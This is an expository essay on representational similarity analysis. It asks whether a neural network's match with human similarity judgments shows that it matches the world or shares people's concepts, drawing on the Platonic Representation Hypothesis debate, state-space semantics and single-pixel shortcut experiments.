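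But some of the structure of color similarity seems to be weaker without sight. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people judged how natural it sounds to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found it most natural for two red objects, less so for a red and a purple one, and least for a red and a blue one, but the similarity of the colors had a larger effect on the sighted group. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), blind and sighted people matched tones to color names in similar ways, except that the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green.

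Knowing which colors are alike also differs from using color to judge objects. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color when sorting them into groups. Similarly, when prompted with hex codes, models in the GPT-3.5 family rated colors much as people do, but Du and colleagues found no dimensions for red, white or black in ChatGPT-3.5's choices among everyday objects.

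## Whether a match with people is evidence of a match with the world

Researchers can check whether a network's similarities follow wavelength or frequency by measuring those quantities. Nobody has a comparable measurement for lions, banjos and printers, so people's similarity judgments are used as a substitute. But even if people's similarities match the world, a network whose similarities match people's may not match the world. The inference would be valid if both matches were perfect, but real matches are correlations well below 1, and two good correlations don't guarantee a third.

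### What two correlations imply about a third

Suppose people judge how different two animals are by adding the difference in their body shape to the evolutionary distance between them. The values in this table are invented, with 0 for a small difference and 1 for a large one.

| Pair | Body shape | Descent | People's dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse–donkey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dolphin–shark | 0 | 1 | 1 |
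| dolphin–hippopotamus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| octopus–hummingbird | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A network that responds only to shape has the dissimilarities in the "body shape" column. These correlate at 0.71 with people's judgments, which also correlate at 0.71 with descent, but the network's correlation with descent is exactly 0. People's judgments correlate with both the network and descent because people use both shape and descent.

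In general, let *a* be the network's correlation with people and *b* be people's correlation with a physical reference. The network's correlation with the physical reference must then lie between

*ab* − √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)] and *ab* + √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

These limits follow from treating each list of dissimilarities, with its mean subtracted, as an arrow. The correlation of two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.6 means an angle of about 53 degrees. If the network's arrow and the world's arrow are each at that angle to people's arrow, they can be as much as 106 degrees apart, on opposite sides of it, which gives a correlation of −0.28. They can also lie on the same side and coincide, which gives a correlation of 1.

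| Network with people | People with the world | Lowest possible network with the world | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 |

When *a* and *b* are both positive, the third correlation is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. The same limits hold for Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations of ranks, as long as all three cover the same pairs of items.

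Many of the correlations in this field are too low for a match with people to guarantee a close match with the world. Folk classifications of living things correlated with the scientific tree at about 0.75 for groups such as oak or robin, and at about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's judgments of everyday objects at 0.70. If a network matched people that well on living things, its correlation with the scientific tree could be anywhere from 0.05 to almost 1 if people's own correlation with the tree is 0.75, and from −0.27 to 0.97 if it is 0.5.

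### Partial correlation

When a physical reference exists, researchers can measure the network's correlation with it, *c*, directly. They can then use human judgments to test whether the network matches the world in ways those judgments can't account for. A partial correlation like the one Igali and Shamoi used measures this, with people's judgments in place of CIELAB. The limits above are the values of *c* at which this partial correlation reaches −1 or 1.

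Partial correlations can help distinguish a network that copied people from one that learned about the same world separately. Suppose the correlation between the network and people, *a*, is 0.5, and the correlation between people and the world, *b*, is 0.8. If the network got everything it has in common with the world from people, the correlation between the network and the world, *c*, should be *ab*, or 0.40. If the network and people each learned from the world and have nothing else in common, *a* should equal *bc*, so *c* should be about 0.63.

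| | Network learned from people | Network and people learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the world | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Network with the world, controlling for people | 0 | 0.43 |
| Network with people, controlling for the world | 0.33 | 0 |

Real networks are likely to learn partly from people and partly from the world directly, and noise in human judgments can make copying look like separate learning. Suppose a network learned only from people, and that it correlates at 0.8 with their true similarities, which correlate at 0.8 with the world. The network's correlation with the world is 0.64, and the partial correlation controlling for people's true similarities is 0. But if the measured judgments are noisy and correlate at only 0.8 with the true similarities, their correlations with the network and with the world both fall to 0.64. Controlling for the measured judgments then gives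 a partial correlation of 0.39, and the network seems to match the world in ways that people don't.

The choice of physical reference can mislead in the opposite direction. If the reference covers only body mass, a network and people may still agree after controlling for mass because both also respond to shape. Shape is a property of the world too, so this agreement would not show that the network copied people.

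Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing items for which the human and physical references are nearly uncorrelated. A network then can't match one merely by matching the other. If the correlation between the references, *b*, is 0, a network that correlates at 0.8 with people can correlate at no more than 0.6 with the physical reference.

### Do people's similarities follow the world?

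Shepard gave an evolutionary reason to think that human similarity judgments reflect the world. Natural selection gave hawks sharp eyes as well as sharp talons. Genes that build in a lasting fact about the environment should outcompete genes that require each animal to learn it by trial and error, which can be fatal. For example, animals isolated from daily changes in light and temperature still keep to a cycle of about 24 hours.

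Much of Shepard's evidence concerns motion. When a screen alternates between two views of the same shape in different positions, people see one object moving back and forth, although nothing on the screen moves. Shepard attributes this to a built-in assumption that objects persist. If the shapes are flat mirror images, no rigid movement within the plane can turn one into the other, and people see the shape flip over through the third dimension. If they are solid mirror images, a rigid movement would require a fourth dimension. People never report seeing such a movement, and usually see part of the object twist as if on a swivel joint.

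These experiments suggest that perception follows the geometry of three-dimensional space more closely than the laws of motion. Without outside forces, an object's center of mass moves in a straight line, yet people tend to see a curved path when the two views differ in orientation. They also prefer to see an object turn around an axis of symmetry, even when its mass would favor a different axis. Shepard's explanation is that geometrical constraints apply to more of what animals encounter, so perception had more opportunity to adapt to them through evolution.

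His claim about color is also limited. He argues that color vision compensates for changes in natural light, so that a surface keeps its color as the light changes. This compensation doesn't require the distances between hues to match differences in wavelength, and on the hue circle they don't.

The part of the article most relevant to comparisons of everyday objects is about kinds. In it, Shepard argues that objects that matter to an animal in the same way, for example because they are edible, poisonous or dangerous, usually form a connected region in the space of possible objects (the article was reprinted in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2001). An animal that gets sick from one berry therefore does well to avoid similar berries. This is a reason to expect people's similarity judgments to follow differences that mattered to their ancestors, and AligNet's modest gains at telling species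 apart fit that expectation. It is a much weaker reason to trust people's judgments about banjos and printers. Even a berry's importance depends on the animal's body, since some berries that poison people are food for birds.

### Learning from the statistics of an environment

People could also learn similarities that match the world, and so could networks. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how this happens in a deep linear network, which has several layers that each only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties through one hidden layer.

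In a slightly extended version of their example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A singular value decomposition breaks this table of items and properties into independent patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The pattern common to all the items has a singular value of √7, or 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has a value of √3, or 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a value of 1. The network learns stronger patterns faster, so it separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. Between these two stages, it can wrongly predict that salmon fly, much as young children sometimes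 believe that worms have bones.

After training, each item's position along a distinction in the hidden layer is proportional to the square root of that distinction's singular value. The dot products of the hidden vectors therefore weight each distinction by its singular value, while the dot products of the predicted properties weight it by the singular value squared.

| Pair | Similarity in the hidden layer | Similarity of the predicted properties |
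|---|---|---|
| canary with itself | 1.59 | 3 |
| canary–salmon | 0.59 | 2 |
| canary–oak | 0.23 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues write this relation as

Σʸ = (Σʰ)²

where Σʰ is the table of similarities in the hidden layer, Σʸ is the table for the network's behavior, and squaring means multiplying the table by itself as a matrix. The two tables contain the same distinctions, but behavior exaggerates the strong ones. The division between animals and plants is 1.73 times as strong as the one between canary and salmon in the hidden layer, and 3 times as strong in behavior.

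The theory also predicts that two networks trained in the same environment will have identical similarity matrices if both find the smallest weights that solve the task. Their individual units can still respond quite differently. Saxe and colleagues tentatively suggest that something like this may explain why similarity matrices from human and monkey visual cortex resemble each other.

The result depends on starting with small random weights. Networks that start with large weights can learn the same predictions but end up with different similarities in the hidden layer, which no longer match behavior. This can happen even in a network this simple, because doubling all the weights into one hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the unit contribute four times as much to the dot products in the hidden layer.

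The "environment" here is a table of items and properties, and in this example someone wrote the table. This is the more important limitation for the question of whether people's similarities follow the world, because a network trained on properties that people find worth mentioning will learn the similarities in what people mention.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that networks come to match the world. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and texts correspond to the shadows. Because the same world produces both, models trained on either should come to resemble each other. The argument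 relies on a common cause, as in the case where a network and people learn separately.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three reasons for networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are better at finding the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

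In their main test, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbors according to a vision network, and the ten nearest neighbors of its caption according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two neighbors in ten were the same. This is still far above the score of about 0.01 expected from two unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

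They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of separate events. The network in this argument learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and under some further conditions, the dot product of its vectors for *a* and *b* comes to equal the following quantity, plus a constant:

ln[*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

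This is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*. It compares how often they occur together, *P*(*a*, *b*), with how often they would by chance. If canoes appear in 10% of scenes and rivers in 20%, then 2% of scenes would contain both by chance. If 8% do, the value is ln 4, or 1.39.

The next assumption is that observation is one-to-one, so that every event has its own image and its own description. In that case, images and descriptions have the same probabilities as the events, and a vision network and a language model must end up with the same table of similarities.

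Ordinary descriptions aren't one-to-one. Suppose ferries also appear in 10% of scenes, but only 1% of scenes contain both a ferry and a river. The value for ferries and rivers is ln(0.01/0.02), or −0.69. If captions call both canoes and ferries "boats", a language model gets a single value for boats and rivers, ln(0.09/0.04), or 0.81. A vision network can learn that canoes tend to appear with rivers and ferries don't, but a language model can't learn this from the captions.

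Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when each observation corresponds to exactly one state of the world. They add that words may never fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph. They suggest that representations will converge as far as the shared information allows, and found that more detailed captions improved the match between image and text representations.

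Even in the idealized world, networks converge on similarities that differ from people's. A dog and its leash often occur together, so their dot product should be high. People consider dogs and wolves very alike, but the two seldom appear in the same scene. A match with human similarity judgments is therefore not a direct test of whether a network has the statistical model this argument describes.

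The only comparison with people in Huh and colleagues' case study involves color. They found that colors have roughly the same arrangement in CIELAB, in language models, and in a representation based on which colors occur together in small photographs. But CIELAB is based on human color perception, and the photographs came from cameras designed for human eyes, so the agreement can't show whether the common cause is light or human color vision.

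### How much do networks converge?

Later studies have questioned how strong the convergence is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), give positive scores even to random vectors, and these scores rise as the number of units grows relative to the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best score is higher even by chance.

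Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. If *s* is the raw score and τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.40 gives a calibrated score of 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with how good the language models were. Afterward, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in the scores with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation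 Hypothesis.

Searching for the best layer also affects comparisons with people. A study that reports only the layer that best matches human judgments should repeat the search on shuffled data before comparing a deep network with a shallow one.

But the neighbors that networks agree on may not be very close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. In such a small set, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. When they searched 15 million images and captions, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When they enlarged the neighborhoods to keep them at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language remained stable.

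This is consistent with representations that agree on coarse categories but arrange the items within them differently. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA on ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. The correlation between vision and language models was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest dimensions of each, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker dimensions, so those dimensions weren't just noise.

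Koepke and colleagues also measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that newer language models no longer followed the upward trend. The captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with vision networks on several sets of captions. On the short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the overlap with a vision network correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On detailed captions written for the purpose, the correlation was 0.66, and still 0.59 after the researchers shortened those captions to a tenth of their length.

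So the trend seems to continue when the text describes the picture in enough detail, but the agreement is still limited. With good captions, the best overlap between separately trained vision and language models was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbors, so their scores again measure fairly coarse agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence comes from a much weaker kind of agreement than the very demanding kind that the hypothesis predicts.

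None of these comparisons includes a measurement of the world. They show that networks share some structure, part of which is best explained by a common source. DINOv2 was trained without captions and the language models were trained without pictures, so neither can have got this structure directly from the other, but people took the photographs and wrote the texts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious, and that something other than correlation has to settle what the networks represent.

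### The world as people experience it

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

1. Models of different languages and kinds of data have a common structure.
2. The amount of common structure is growing.
3. The common structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

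The other claims all depend on the first, but none of them follows from it. Models could share an inaccurate structure, or an accurate one that doesn't describe anything fundamental. Ramidi and Scharp defend the first claim, reject the last and take no position on the rest.

One of their arguments against the last claim is that models share structure for things that don't exist. The English and Portuguese words for a dragon both have vectors near those for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents, but real dragons can't explain this because there are none. A network could match people's judgments about dragons, unicorns and mermaids perfectly, but no one could compute a physical reference for these creatures.

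They also argue that some descriptions depend on the observer. If someone warms one hand, cools the other and then puts both in room-temperature water, the water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Words such as "the" and "if" don't seem to stand for anything in the world.

Their own explanation is that texts, images and recordings have similar patterns because people made them all. Things that occur together in human experience also occur together in what people write, photograph and record. The shared patterns therefore reflect the world as people experience it.

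Recording equipment adds to this. Standard photographs record only light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometers, the range people can see. Image compression throws away details that people tend not to notice, and audio recordings use sampling rates suited to human hearing. Photographers usually work at human eye level. A species that flew, or lived deep underwater, would collect very different data. Huh and colleagues accept that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make the systems more alike.

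These arguments are strong against the claim about fundamental reality, but most researchers don't need a claim that strong. A network can be right or wrong about water temperature, dogs and rivers, even though none of them is fundamental. It is more useful to ask whether the common structure is accurate, a question Ramidi and Scharp leave open.

Human involvement doesn't always make a structure less accurate. A camera that discards ultraviolet light still records the shapes of real things, and people can likewise omit features of the world without distorting the rest. But people also add things that don't exist, such as dragons. When a network matches people, the match could come from features of the world that people kept or from features that they added, and we can distinguish the two only with an independent measurement.

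### Choosing a physical reference for everyday objects

We can measure everyday objects directly, but we have to choose which properties to measure and how to weight them, and the objects don't determine which weighting is right. Suppose a steel spoon is 18 centimeters long, a wooden spoon is 25 and a steel key is 6. The steel spoon is closer to the wooden spoon in length but closer to the key in density. If we divide each difference by the largest one for that property and add the results with equal weight, the steel spoon is closer to the key (a total difference of 0.63, against 1.37 for the wooden spoon). If length counts five times as much as density, it is closer to the wooden spoon (2.84, against 3.16 for the key).

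Measuring more properties doesn't remove the choice, because someone still has to decide which properties to measure and whether ten measurements of shape should count ten times as much as one measurement of weight. Function is even harder to measure, because it depends on people. A hammer and a saw are alike because people use both to build things, and a measurement that left people out would not capture that similarity.

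The weights could come from the statistics of the properties. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, a property counts for more if it varies together with many others. They calculate that a network can discover a category of 40 objects that share 40 features within a noisy set of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, without being told which objects or features belong together. Birds tend to have feathers, wings and beaks and to lay eggs, but blue things have little in common besides their color. This is a good reason to weight differences between birds and other animals more heavily than differences in color.

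Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) see no consensus on what networks are converging on. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, they similarly propose that it is the pattern of which objects have which attributes. To test this, they trained a second network to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features. These features often matched better across vision and language models than the original activations did.

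Both proposals reduce the arbitrariness, but neither removes it. Covariation can determine the weights only after someone has supplied the objects and properties, and a list with many properties of tools would give different weights from a list with many properties of animals. Bangachev and colleagues extracted their features from networks, so those features can't serve as an independent check on the same networks. The researchers also found that language models agree better about common words than rare ones. They attribute this to the models having more data on common words, and how often a word occurs depends on what people choose to write about.

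### Maps and simulated worlds

The choice of properties is much easier to justify when the claim is specific. If the claim is that a network represents where towns are, the relevant reference is the distance between them, because a network that gets those distances wrong is wrong about location. Latitude and longitude determine the distances, so no one has to judge whether two towns are alike. A phylogeny has a similar advantage as a reference for the descent of species.

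Maps are also useful because people make mistakes about where places are. Reno is about 300 kilometers from San Francisco and 550 from Las Vegas, but someone who relies on state borders might put it closer to Las Vegas because both are in Nevada. If a network's distances matched the map in many such cases while people's judgments followed the borders, the network's accuracy could not come from copying those judgments. It could still come from text about roads and journeys.

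A low correlation with the map would be harder to interpret. A network's vectors for towns may also reflect population, language and climate, which would lower the correlation even if the vectors represented location accurately. Researchers could look for location with a fitted comparison, tested on towns left out of the fitting. They should also score a count of how often towns appear together in text as a baseline, since neighboring towns are probably mentioned together more often.

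In a simulated world, researchers know all the causes because they programmed them. Ramidi and Scharp recommend producing images, sounds and descriptions from one virtual world and checking whether separately trained networks recover its underlying factors. Researchers could then add noise to the images, or omit facts from the descriptions, and see which similarities disappear. They could also make the descriptions misleading, for example by giving two very different objects the same name, to see whether a network then represents those objects as similar.

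*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) separates the world from the process that generates data about it. Models trained on entirely different sets of tasks developed similar representations, which partly supports the idea that more tasks leave fewer possible solutions. But similar representations did not guarantee that the models would handle new information the same way. When further training introduced new entities, some tasks caused a model to represent them separately from the rest of the world. A good match on familiar items may therefore not extend to new ones.

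Simulations help only if researchers compare the network with the simulated world. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in five simulated settings, such as navigating a maze or pushing a block. The models received their visual input from different pretrained networks. The models based on transformers, a common network design, tended to become more alike during training, while one based on an older design did not. The researchers compared the models with one of the successful ones, which they don't assume is the ideal representation. A simulator can also supply the objects' positions at every step, and scoring each model against these would show whether the models were becoming more accurate as well as more alike.

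## Whether a match can show what a network's states represent

Even if the similarities between a network's states perfectly matched the positions of objects in a simulated world, it would still be unclear whether any state is *about* a position. The widths of a tree's rings match the history of wet and dry years, but nobody thinks a ring can be mistaken about the weather. Claims about what a state represents therefore need more support than claims about similarity, and they can also be circular when the reference is human.

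### The circular argument

The circular version has three steps:

1. A network's state is about dogs because it has the same place in the network's geometry as dogs have in people's.
2. That place in people's geometry belongs to dogs because people's own states there are about dogs.
3. So the network's state is about dogs because people's states are.

The second step assumes what needs explaining, which is how any state comes to be about dogs. The content ascribed to the network is only taken from the human judgments it is compared with. *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging* (Roskies 2021) makes a similar point about brain research. When researchers compare brain activity with some other structure, the content they ascribe to the activity is "derivative on the content ascribed to that structure", and they usually assume a theory of content without stating it.

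Relying on the content of people's states is a problem if the match is supposed to *give* the network's state its content. If people's states also got their content only by matching someone else's, no state would have any content for another to get. People's states may instead get their content in another way. For example, a person's state may represent dogs because of that person's history of dealing with dogs. In that case, the history explains the content, and the researcher has to ask whether the network has anything like it.

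The match could instead be *evidence* that the network's state is about dogs, just as people test a new thermometer against one they trust. This test isn't circular, because people have independent grounds for trusting the old thermometer. But two instruments' readings can change together even when they measure different things. If a hiker carries a trusted thermometer and an unlabeled altimeter up a mountain, and the air cools by 6.5 degrees with each kilometer, the two readings will change in perfect step. The hiker could discover the difference in a heated hut, where only the thermometer's reading would rise.

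A match with human similarity judgments is weaker evidence the more easily a network could produce it while responding to different properties than people do. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to respond to the same properties of animals as people do or to different ones. If the first kind of network would get a high match score 90% of the time and the second kind 30%, a high score raises the probability of the first kind from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the second kind would get a high score 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%.

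Calibration becomes circular when trust in the reference depends on the system under test. For example, it would be circular to argue that people's similarity judgments are accurate because networks share them, and then use those judgments to show that the networks' similarities are accurate. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, gives a real example from neuroscience. Many researchers trust data-driven methods partly because a few variables seem to capture most of the variation in brain activity, but most of the evidence for this comes from the same methods.

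A third possibility is that the match shows only that the two systems are alike. This claim can't be circular because it doesn't mention content, and it may be all that a psychologist needs from a model of human judgment. But the word "representational" makes it easy to claim more. Roskies points out that the word has a mathematical sense in "representational geometry", and that a point in such a space need not be a representation in the psychological sense.

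### Churchland's state spaces

In the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory, geometry is more than evidence of content, because a concept's content depends on where it lies relative to other concepts in a space of possible activations. Critics named this theory state-space semantics. If it is right, a network's own geometry would supply its content, with no need for a human reference. But Churchland still had to explain when two systems have the same content.

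Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the theory in 1992. If a concept's content depends on its relations to all other concepts, what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "light bulb". They argued that this dependence, which philosophers call holism, would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

They also argued that Churchland couldn't say when two people have similar concepts. Positions are comparable only within the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. But sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain.

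### Laakso and Cottrell's color networks

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell accepted that content depends on relations but denied that the spaces need the same dimensions. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own spaces. To measure this, they correlated the distances between activation vectors in one network with those in another, which is essentially RSA.

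Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured the light from each sample at 61 wavelengths. In the first experiment, they kept 12 of the 61 readings and encoded them in three ways: as numbers between 0 and 1, as binary digits, and as bumps of activity spread over several input units. They thought of the encodings as the sense organs of different species. A fourth encoding contained only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

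They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and used only the plain readings (this time all 61) and the list numbers.

| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with the same encoding and different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Networks with different encodings of the readings | above 0.8 |
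| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all given plain readings | 0.93 on average |
| Hidden layer and the plain readings themselves | 0.23 on average |
| Networks given plain readings and networks given list numbers (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The low correlation with the readings shows that the networks had not simply copied their input. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons can represent the world in similar ways. They also concluded that their measure is a robust criterion of similar content.

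Some agreement between the encodings was to be expected, because distances in the plain readings and in the bumps already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and both correlated at about 0.6 with distances in the binary digits. The list numbers are a harder test, because their distances barely correlated with those in the other encodings. The list was sorted by color, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a network could learn the categories from the numbers without any information about light.

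In the first experiment, networks given list numbers correlated somewhat less with the other networks than those networks did with each other. In the second, the correlation was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was probably due to shorter training. If longer training had raised it to 0.9, the two kinds of network would have very similar content by their criterion, even though one responds to light and the other to places in a list.

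The shared labels alone could produce such a match. If training moved all the samples of each color to a single point and kept the five points equally far apart, any two networks with the same labels would correlate at 1, whatever their inputs measured.

### Same distances, different dimensions

Churchland considered Laakso and Cottrell's method a decisive answer. In 1998 he argued that people need only similar content, not identical content, and that the method measures similarity. Fodor and Lepore replied a year later that he had missed the point. They doubted that similar distances meant similar content, though they had never doubted that someone could find a way to compare distances across spaces.

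*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives the example of two people's concepts of a dog. One person represents animals by size and speed, and places the dog at small size and medium speed. The other represents them by usefulness and furriness, and places the dog at low usefulness and medium furriness. If the other animals' positions also match, the distances between animals are the same for both people, even though they represent different things about dogs. It is also unclear how to compare someone who represents loyalty with someone who doesn't, because the answer depends on how much loyalty matters to the concept of a dog.

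This example leaves out the labels that RSA has. Laakso and Cottrell labeled each point with the sample that produced it, and researchers who use RSA know which picture produced each vector. Without the labels, distances may not show which state goes with which thing. For example, five lights evenly spaced around the hue circle can be matched to five states in ten ways that all preserve the distances. So a causal link from things to states already settles part of what Churchland wanted geometry to settle. But the link identifies only the object that caused a state, not whether the state registers the dog's size or its usefulness.

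Kieval describes an alternative, proposed by several philosophers, that avoids holism: content belongs to clusters of nearby points rather than to exact positions. Two networks could then both have a dog cluster even if they arranged the points for light bulbs quite differently, so concepts could be compared one at a time. But the two networks could still form their dog clusters from different properties of dogs.

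### Networks that rely on one pixel

Fodor and Lepore's two people are imaginary, and it might seem unlikely that real systems would respond to different properties and still have matching geometries. It is easy to arrange for the dog, wolf, salmon and truck, however. Suppose each picture has one white pixel in its top row, in column 10 for the dog, 11 for the wolf, 13 for the salmon and 0 for the truck. A network that registers only the pixel's column has these distances:

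| Pair | Distance between pixels | Rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wolf–salmon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–salmon | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| dog–truck | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| wolf–truck | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| salmon–truck | 13 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation with people's judgments is a perfect 1, compared with 0.71 for the original toy network.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, did this with real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from ten categories, such as airplanes and dogs. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose location indicated the category. For some of these copies, they chose the locations so that the distances between them closely matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network.

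The copies learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was there and little better than chance when it wasn't. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the copies with the chosen pixel locations matched the ordinary network's geometry almost as well as a second ordinary network did. The match was much weaker when the distances between the pixels were unrelated to that geometry.

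The team then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the monkeys' geometry as closely as a network that had learned from ImageNet and the unaltered images.

In both experiments, Dujmović and colleagues used the target geometry to place the pixels or patches. An accidental clue in real photographs would be unlikely to follow the target so closely. Their last experiment is more troubling because they placed the pixels without using the target. They used photographs in six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and, within those, the pixels for faces near each other. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as normally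 trained networks did. The match was significantly lower when the pixel locations were random.

Real photographs probably fall into similar groups whichever of many properties is used to sort them. Dogs and cats are alike in shape, color and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A network that responds mostly to texture could therefore match a reference that reflects shape. This applies to human similarity judgments at least as much as to brain scans, because the judgments separate categories even more strongly.

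A simpler simulation shows how the choice of test items can hide such a difference. Each object is a point with two coordinates. One system compares objects by straight-line distance, and the other by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

| Test items | Centers of the two categories | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dogs and airplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

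Both systems separate birds from bicycles, so their geometries match closely on those items. But dogs and airplanes lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles barely separates them, and the match disappears. As with the mountain and the heated hut, the two systems differ only on items for which distance and angle give different results.

None of this proves that real networks match people because of such clues, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found one in an existing dataset. Their experiments do make it more plausible that a network would get a high score while responding to the wrong properties, so a high score is weaker evidence of shared content.

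### Replies in defense of RSA

Someone who shares Churchland's view could accept the experiments and reject the conclusion. If content consists of relations among states, the ordinary network and the pixel network have similar content by definition, however they got it. Dujmović and colleagues connect this reply to Fodor and Lepore's old criticism of holism. They add that the reply hides differences that psychologists care about, such as whether people recognize objects by shape or by how shiny they are. The reply also oddly implies that the pixel network's state for a picture of a dog would lose its content if someone removed that single pixel, because removing it changes the network's geometry.

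Another reply is that science always leaves things out. Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen compare the move from individual neurons to geometry with peeling a layer off an onion. The geometry omits how information is spread over the neurons, but later stages of processing may not need that information. Dujmović and colleagues agree that this is useful, but object that the geometry also omits which properties of the pictures the system responds to.

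Kieval's defense is more helpful because it comes with a test. He argues that RSA can pick out causal patterns that a network and a brain share even though they are made of different parts. His example is a chess program. Someone could predict the next screen from every pixel on the current one, but predicting it from the positions of the pieces is far more efficient. The positions give less detail, but they capture a real pattern that would survive small changes to the pixels.

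By this standard, the pixel network doesn't share the ordinary network's pattern. Changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog makes almost no difference to the ordinary network's answer but can completely change the pixel network's. A researcher who wants to claim a shared pattern therefore has to check whether the match holds when the pictures are changed. Dujmović and colleagues similarly recommend "controversial stimuli", pictures chosen because different models make conflicting predictions about them.

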